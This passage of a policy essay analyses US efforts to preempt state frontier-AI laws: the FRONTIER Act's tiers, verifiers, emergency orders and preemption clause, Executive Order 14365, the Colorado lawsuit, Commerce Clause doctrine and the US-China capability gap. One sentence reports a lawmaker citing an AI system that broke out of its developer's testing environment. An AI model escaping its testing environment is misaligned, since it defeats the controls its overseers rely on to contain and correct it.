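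The draft put federal duties on frontier developers, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that it borrowed heavily from the state frontier laws. The draft also protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. But the main frontier duties, in sections 111 and 112, would have expired after three years too. Unless Congress acted, they would have lapsed just as states regained the power to enforce their own.

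For smaller developers, the draft would have worked as a moratorium. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists two California laws that the draft would have displaced in whole or in part. AB 2013 requires model developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft limited mandatory transparency reports to frontier developers and replaced the watermarking mandate with voluntary federal standards. A startup would therefore no longer have had to comply with AB 2013, and would have had no equivalent federal duty. That part of the draft would again raise the *Murphy* question, because the federal rules would not have regulated the companies that the draft freed from state law.

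Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, made the case about China most directly. She warned against "regulat[ing] ourselves into falling behind China" with fifty state laws, in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In the same announcement, Trahan spoke of the threats that AI itself poses to national security. The draft was an attempt to satisfy both Houchin's case for fewer rules on developers and Trahan's case for effective ones.

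Critics objected to how much authority states would lose and how quickly. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On June 16, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Their letter warned that a freeze would keep legislators from acting while AI advanced quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

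### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposal over the next seven weeks and introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill drops the three-year limit, so both its federal duties and its restrictions on states would be permanent. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and receive the reports.

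The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws but sorts developers into three tiers. The financial tests cover a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Financial test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Transparency reports and incident reports |
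| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Adding a spending test changes which companies have the heavier duties. A frontier developer that earned $200 million a year and spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws. One that earned $700 million a year and spent $900 million on AI over three years would count as large only under the state laws.

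The bill is stricter than the state laws on stolen models. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or copying of them, counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If a Chinese intelligence service copied an American model, the developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having reason to believe the theft had occurred. That duty is one of the best national-security arguments for a federal rule, though it supports a floor as well as a ceiling.

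The bill would also give the federal government more sensitive information than the public gets. A developer could redact its published documents for national-security reasons, but it would have to send the Under Secretary the full versions. If it supplied a new model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could postpone the public transparency report as long as the Under Secretary had a copy by the time of deployment.

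#### Independent verification

Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois requires. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and other safeguards were good enough, which none of the three state laws requires.

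The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. It sets no maximum level of risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would fail a less useful one. The bill does not list which benefits count, so a developer could argue that they include a military advantage over China. The security argument for building a model quickly would then also be an argument that the model was safe enough to release.

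At least every six months, the verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge the response. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

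The bill makes verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A verifier that approved an unsafe model would therefore have little to fear from lawsuits, but it could lose its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had verified failed the risk test, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

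#### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait.

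A provisional order would last at most 45 days. Suppose the Secretary serves one on March 1 and the developer requests a hearing on March 11, the last day allowed. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, by April 10. If the decision takes all 30 days, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires on April 15.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A dangerous model could therefore stay off the market indefinitely, but the government would have to justify the order again about four times a year.

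Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Developers could challenge final orders in the federal district court in Washington. Civil penalties for violating an order would reach $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order through distillation.

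The bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The president could not use a general emergency statute for that purpose unless the statute expressly referred to section 8. This limit applies only when the government acts because of that risk, so it would not cover an order giving the military priority access to a developer's computers.

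#### What states would lose

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

The word "new" makes the clause less clear than the summary, and deleting it would remove most of the doubt. "New" could refer to obligations beyond the federal ones, which would displace the three existing state laws wherever their requirements differ, or to obligations that states create after Congress acts, which would leave all three laws in place. The clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which favors the sponsors' broader reading, as does their summary. But the summary is not part of the statute, and a court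 that applied the presumption against preemption could choose the narrower reading.

If the sponsors' reading is right, states would lose their rules before the federal ones were fully in place, so parts of the bill would work like a moratorium for several months. Section 9 has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident-reporting system. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first organization able to take them on received a license.

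Section 9 also covers more models than the federal duties do. It bars state disclosure rules about the catastrophic risks of "an AI model," without limiting the phrase to models above 10^26 operations. California could not extend its transparency reports to smaller models, even though Kaplan's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's recent releases fall below the threshold. The Under Secretary could not extend the federal reports to them either, because the bill allows that official only to raise the threshold.

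In other ways, the bar is narrow. It covers disclosure, auditing and reporting but does not mention direct safety standards. It would not seem to cover a state law that required developers to keep model weights secure, or prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, unless the law required outside approval. Developers could still argue that such a law obstructed the federal scheme. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they govern how a company treats its employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal rules.

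The savings clauses in section 9(c) preserve four kinds of state law:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, if they put no substantive obligations on developers over development, training, evaluation or release
- laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI

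A family could therefore still sue a developer for negligence under ordinary state law. The clause on state purchasing avoids the most doubtful part of the 2025 moratorium. The bill is much safer from a challenge under *Murphy* because it regulates frontier developers directly, although its bar on disclosure rules for smaller models could still prompt one.

States could enforce the federal rules but not strengthen them, much as with nutrition labels. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for violations, although a federal suit over the same conduct would pause the state's suit.

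#### The argument for the narrower bill

The sponsors' arguments changed along with the text. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte still promised to keep the United States ahead in AI, but none of the six sponsors mentioned China by name. Houchin, who had warned in June about falling behind China, now cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She called for innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries."

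Some skeptics supported the narrower bill. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose doubts about preemption by executive order appear above, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he noted flaws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Their support is evidence that the federal duties are serious, but it does not show that national security requires overriding stricter state laws.

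### Trahan's floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a revised summary that changes section 9(b) to what she calls "floor preemption." Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that state laws more protective than the federal bill would survive, though the full text had not yet been released.

The outcome then depends on whether the law compares whole statutes or individual provisions. If the July bill's duties stayed the same, SB 53 would be weaker on incident reporting, because it allows 15 days and the bill allows 72 hours. It would be stronger in covering the developer that earns $700 million a year but spends too little on AI to count as large under federal law. Comparing whole statutes might displace SB 53's disclosure duties and free that company from publishing a framework, while comparing individual provisions would keep that duty in place.

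Some rules are hard to rank as more or less protective. Suppose a state required developers to publish detailed results from bioweapons tests. State officials could call the rule more protective because independent scientists could find mistakes, while federal security officials could call it less protective because the results might help someone build a weapon.

The reported summary of the proposal leaves open who would decide whether a state law is preempted, but past federal laws offer several models. If Congress named no one, courts would decide whenever a developer challenged a state law or raised preemption as a defense. For medical privacy, federal regulations define when a state rule is "more stringent," and courts apply the definition. Under the car-emissions waiver, California first determines that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and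 the Environmental Protection Agency can refuse the waiver only on limited grounds.

Congress could also give the decision to the Under Secretary for AI Security, who could use classified information that a judge or state official might not see. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and an administration opposed to state regulation could find that few state laws were more protective than federal law, which would turn the floor into nearly a ceiling. A right to prompt court review would limit that risk, and so would a rule that state laws stay in force until someone shows that they are weaker.

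Broadband Breakfast asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. For the three frontier laws, it may mostly avoid that because of their clauses on equivalent federal rules. The July bill's 72-hour deadline and broader definition of an incident would probably count as equivalent in California and New York. Illinois is less certain because the federal audit checks only whether a developer followed its framework, while Illinois's audit also covers transparency duties.

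A floor would still let states add stricter rules later, which is the industry's larger worry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, not just the three frontier laws.

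### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire with the old Congress unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it with the ceiling, the floor or a compromise between them.

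Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Her move to a floor makes her version easier for Democrats to accept, but it may lose Republican votes. The bill would also need President Trump's signature, and in its March 2026 recommendations the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a party-line version of either design would probably fail.

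Attaching preemption to the annual defense bill remains a possible shortcut, and Congress was still working on the bill in early December. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the preemption fight mentions no such attempt. This is only weak evidence that the bill contains no preemption provision, since leaders can add provisions late in the negotiations, as they tried to do in 2025.

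## Executive action against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after Republicans gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so this one called for lawsuits, a funding condition, agency statements and a request to Congress. A year later, these efforts had helped put Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination on hold. They had not displaced any part of SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

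### The order and its deadlines

Trump opens his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), with national security. He writes that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security," that the country is "in a race with adversaries," and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He does not name China or give an example of a state law that has weakened American defense.

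His specific objections to state laws have less to do with security. He argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also objects that some laws put ideological bias into models, and that Colorado's might force them to give false answers. The startup complaint hardly applies to SB 53, which puts most of its duties on large developers.

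The order does not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure and reporting duties. The provision closest to them directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may compel companies to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment.

Most of the order's deadlines fell on March 11, 2026. In a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom found that only the Justice Department had acted on time.

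| Instrument | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished as of June 22 |
| Commerce Department notice on broadband funds | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished as of June 22 |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list as of June 22 |
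| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1 |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | Published March 20 |

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum dated January 9, gave the new task force the sole job of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The memorandum repeats Trump's sentence about national security but does not include the National Security Division among the offices that supply members. Members come from the department's senior offices, the Solicitor General's office, and the Civil Division, though the attorney general may add other offices. The task force must consult White House advisers on AI, science, economic policy, and law, but it need not consult the national security adviser or the Defense Department.

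The order suggests suing when a state law regulates interstate commerce in a way the Constitution forbids, when federal regulations already in force override it, or when it is illegal for some other reason. Bullock, writing about a leaked draft of the order, expected the argument from existing regulations to be of little use because few federal AI rules existed for state laws to conflict with. He also pointed out that companies could bring such cases without the government's help. As of November 2025, he knew of no company that had done so against the best-known state AI laws.

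### The Commerce Department's list and the broadband money

Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws. The task force was to consider suing over laws on the list, and states with listed laws were to lose some of their broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission's 90-day period would start only when Commerce published the list. Commerce missed its deadline for publishing it, which delayed several of the order's other measures.

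The order threatens funding from BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program that Senator Cruz had tried to use for his moratorium. The threat covers money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks, which Bullock reports may exceed $21 billion. Unlike Cruz's final version, the order threatens money that the program had already allocated to the states, and it does so without statutory backing.

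States could argue that the broadband statute does not let Commerce withhold money over an unrelated policy, that taking back grants for that reason is arbitrary, or that the threat is unconstitutionally coercive. Bullock finds each argument at least somewhat plausible but says he does not know who would win. The order requires Commerce's notice to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects, but not to explain any threat to national security. The broadband explanation seems designed to answer the complaint that AI laws have nothing to do with broadband.

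The order also tells agencies to consider whether they can require states to stop enforcing AI laws while receiving other discretionary grants. According to Bullock, such grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments. Even a condition that courts would eventually reject could deter a state that cannot afford to wait years for the money. In June 2026, the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to withhold funds (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

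### The two federal commissions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, has the role most relevant to the frontier laws. The order directs the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If the FCC could lawfully adopt one, that standard might replace much of SB 53 without a vote in Congress.

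The FCC's authority to preempt state AI laws is very doubtful. It can preempt some state laws on telecommunications and information services, but Bullock reports that AI systems are neither under existing precedents. He quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who studied the idea and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility." The FCC could still suggest a standard for Congress to enact.

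The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump told its chairman to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs." Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) says the commission's proposal would apply section 5 to companies that steer a model's answers toward undisclosed aims. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that such steering may deceive customers even when a company does it to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's. When it announced the proposal, the FTC described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation.

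But the proposal also lets a company avoid deceiving people by telling them truthfully what its model is designed to do. A company that did so could obey both section 5 and the state law, which weakens any claim that complying with both is impossible. Like the FDA's declaration in *Wyeth*, the statement would not preempt state law by itself, though Bullock expected companies to cite it in court.

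The theory has little bearing on SB 53, which does not tell developers what their models must say. As part of its safety framework, a developer might train a model to refuse to help with bioweapons, but a refusal is not a false answer. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

### The Colorado lawsuit

The Justice Department's first move in court against a state AI law targeted Colorado's SB24-205, a 2024 anti-discrimination law covering algorithms used for decisions such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring. The law required AI companies to guard against results that unintentionally disadvantaged people of a particular race or sex, but it exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

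xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. It relied on the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, the court-made rule against state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24 but made only an equal-protection argument. It claimed that the law would push companies to discriminate to even out results, while the exemption would let them discriminate openly in the name of diversity, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Brett Shumate, head of its Civil Division, who said laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security." The release did not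 mention the task force.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, soon joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27 and barred penalties for violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Jung called this the task force's first win, but the judge had not decided whether the law was constitutional.

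Colorado replaced the law on May 14 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, explanations of unfavorable decisions and human review (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). The civil-liberties group EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law drops many of the provisions at issue, which may make some or all of the claims moot.

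The case has continued anyway, and the pause covers the new law too. LawFuel reports that xAI has 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules to ask for an injunction. If the state finished on December 15, xAI could wait until January 12, and the state could not penalize violations until two weeks after the judge ruled. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Colorado scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26 and that enforcement was still on hold earlier that month.

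#### Why the government did not argue national security

National-security concerns do not by themselves make a state law invalid. To challenge one, the Justice Department needs a constitutional provision or federal statute that the law violates, and Congress has passed no statute that reserves AI regulation to the federal government for security reasons. Foreign affairs preemption, the court-made rule that state law yields when it intrudes on foreign policy, might partly make up for the lack of such a statute, but the department did not rely on it in Colorado.

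The department may also have had a procedural reason for the choice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join equal-protection suits about race or sex that the department considers important to the public, but it does not cover suits about burdens on interstate commerce. The department may therefore have chosen the narrow claim more because it was the easiest way into the case than because of its view of the other theories.

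Colorado's law was also an unusually easy target. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Trump's order singled out only Colorado's law. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, disliked it enough to support a federal moratorium. SB 53 would be harder to attack because Newsom still promotes it, and because it has nothing to do with race or sex, so the equal-protection argument could not be reused against it.

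The Justice Department was more cautious in xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images. In its August filing, the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law, Constantin reports, but it argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The judge refused the injunction without discussing whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch. The ruling is therefore little help in predicting how a challenge to another state's AI law would fare.

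As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and California is still suing AI companies. On November 15 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office.

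### The letter to Utah

The White House intervened most directly against a frontier AI bill in February 2026, when it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was categorically opposed to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It did not pass.

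The letter had no legal force, and the bill might have failed without it. Still, such pressure can influence legislators from the president's party without any judge deciding whether the federal government has a case. The White House opposed the bill despite its child-protection plans. The order had excluded state child-safety laws from the preemption that Trump's advisers could recommend to Congress, but that exclusion does not limit what the White House may oppose by other means.

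Other states went ahead with AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following May. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent." Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them.

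### The dormant Commerce Clause

If the task force sued over SB 53, it would probably argue first that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, the first ground listed in Trump's order. The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this a limit on state power that applies even when Congress has not acted. Under that limit, state laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state ones are usually invalid, but laws that treat both alike are much harder to challenge.

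In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court held that such even-handed laws are invalid if their burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Arizona had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in the state instead of at its existing plant in California, so that buyers would know where the melons came from. The Court struck down the order, which would have forced the grower to build a new packing plant costing about $200,000. It also noted that Arizona's rule was not a safety law, and that courts had long accepted local regulation of safety.

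*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were very tightly confined, wherever the farm was. Producers objected that California imports almost all its pork, so its voters were in effect setting rules for farms in other states. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere, and five voted to dismiss the producers' case.

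Bullock reads *Ross* as leaving little room for challenges to laws that do not discriminate, and he calls the argument against the frontier laws "legally meritless." The justices' separate opinions leave slightly more room. Six justices kept the *Pike* test for at least some nondiscriminatory laws, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The producers lost because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh economic costs against a moral benefit such as better treatment of pigs.

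#### The case against SB 53

A challenger to SB 53 would try to use that opening. The law aims to prevent deaths and property damage, which are easier to compare with compliance costs than animal welfare is. Barrett might therefore be willing to weigh those harms against the costs, and the case might at least survive a motion to dismiss.

The challenger would then argue that California is setting national policy. A developer typically trains one model and uses one set of safety practices for the whole country, so it cannot easily follow California's framework rules only in California. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* accuses California and New York of trying to regulate frontier models beyond their borders. If many states did the same, the strictest state would effectively set the rule for everyone.

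The benefits are also uncertain, and most would fall outside California. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act are unlikely to make residents much safer. Kaplan's figures would support that argument, since they suggest that SB 53's main duties do not cover most of Anthropic's recent models. Courts applying *Pike* consider local benefits, but only about one in nine Americans lives in California.

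#### The case for SB 53

California would answer that SB 53 treats every developer alike, wherever it is based. Several of the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters in California and can lobby the state's legislators far more effectively than out-of-state pork producers could. The law also burdens these companies, so it is unlikely to be meant to protect them from outside competition.

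SB 53's burden looks light next to the one in *Ross*, where pork producers lost even though they faced the cost of rebuilding barns and keeping fewer animals in them. SB 53 mostly requires companies to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, and leading developers already publish much of the material. Illinois's yearly audits might be easier to challenge because they cost more.

Bullock doubts that a federal court would replace a legislature's judgment about safety with its own. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a judge might hesitate. Suppose SB 53 cost ten developers $5 million each a year, or $50 million in total. To justify that cost, the law would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 points. If a court counted only California's share of the benefit, the reduction needed for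 the larger disaster would be about nine times larger, but still less than half a point. The challenger would have to show that the costs were clearly excessive, but nobody can measure such small changes in the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

California would therefore probably win, even if a judge let the case proceed to evidence. The national-security argument would add little to the challenger's case. In testimony to the House in 2025, the law scholar Kevin Frazier combined arguments about the Commerce Clause and the AI race against China, but *Pike* concerns burdens on trade between states. A delay that helped China but had little effect on interstate trade would count for little under that test. But Congress can preempt a state law for security reasons even if the law easily passes *Pike*.

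### The White House recommendations

The administration made its security argument for preemption to Congress on March 20, 2026, in the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026). The framework recommends that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. States could keep generally applicable laws, including those that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. They could also keep their zoning powers over data centers and their rules on how state agencies use AI. If California's suit against OpenAI rests on ordinary consumer-protection law, the recommendations would probably leave that legal basis intact.

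The recommendations are much less favorable to the frontier laws. They would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it is "inherently interstate" and matters to foreign policy and national security. SB 53 regulates development directly by requiring companies to plan for the risks of models that only their own staff use.

AI development crosses state lines, since a company may write software in one state, train a model in another and sell access everywhere. That is a good reason to think Congress can regulate AI, but it does not follow that states cannot. States regulate pork and cars, which also cross state lines. If the dormant Commerce Clause already barred states from regulating AI development, the White House would have much less need to ask Congress for a ban.

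The recommendations do not specify the security implications or explain how a state law worsens them. Elsewhere they call for Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. They do not propose requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks, report incidents or protect model weights. They also oppose creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

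If Congress followed these recommendations exactly, the main duties in SB 53 would end without a federal equivalent, and security agencies would depend largely on what developers chose to tell them. The FRONTIER Act also has a national-security rationale, but it would require developers to report a stolen model within 72 hours. A model that could help an enemy build a weapon has security implications under either approach, so those implications alone don't justify giving developers fewer duties.

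## The national-security argument, premise by premise

Advocates of preemption seldom set out the whole national-security argument in one place, but they repeat the same claims. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws that risked "undermining America's leadership position," according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Perry Metzger, who chairs an advocacy group, wrote in Alliance for the Future's *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late* that contradictory state rules would slow American AI and weaken the military while China pushed ahead. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks for temporary preemption, partly to "safeguard national security." In The American Mind's *We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy*, a conservative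 essayist objects to giving any single state so much influence over the country's defense.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. American security depends on staying ahead of China in frontier AI.
2. State laws slow American developers enough to matter.
3. A single federal rule would slow them less without making the country less safe.
4. Federal law should therefore displace the state laws.

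### A lead measured in months

Hacking offers the clearest evidence that a lead in AI matters for security. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing centers tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and other models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the leading American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

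A country with the better model could repair weaknesses in its own systems before a rival learned to exploit them, or break into the rival's systems first. But having the better model would not by itself make the country safe. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

Estimates of the American lead vary with the models and tests used. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the American testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since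 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Kimi K3 made those figures look out of date. Moonshot claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap more precisely. For each open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, it finds the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release in November, and by December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed.

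The gap looks wider on hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, names China's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. None of these measures include unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. Differences in scores also don't translate neatly into time. Caixin Global (2026) reported, for example, that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models just 2.7% apart.

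*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025), by a group of state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued that neither country would win the race, because both build the same kind of model from the same kinds of data, and that any advantage would be small and brief. This prediction has held up fairly well on general tests, but the browser test shows that models released within months of each other can differ in a capability that matters a great deal in a conflict. The same delay also uses up a larger share of a shorter lead. Two weeks is about 6% of an eight-month lead but 15% of a 93-day one.

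The first premise is therefore plausible, at least for hacking. It does not say how much any particular state law would shorten the lead.

### Counting laws instead of costs

Advocates usually support the second premise by counting laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and 131 enacted. The R Street Institute cites a survey that found 57 definitions of AI or automated decision systems in state proposals. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce comes closer to measuring costs. He cites a California privacy rule on algorithms that is projected to cost businesses at least $500 million, and says 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws.

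The privacy rule and the survey concern businesses that use AI, often small ones, while SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 put their main duties on large developers. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with any of these three laws. Gonzalez and colleagues fairly complained that advocates of preemption "don't even bother to estimate" what regulation costs, but Gonzalez and colleagues also gave no estimate when they called the costs trivial for the largest companies.

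#### The $600 billion estimate

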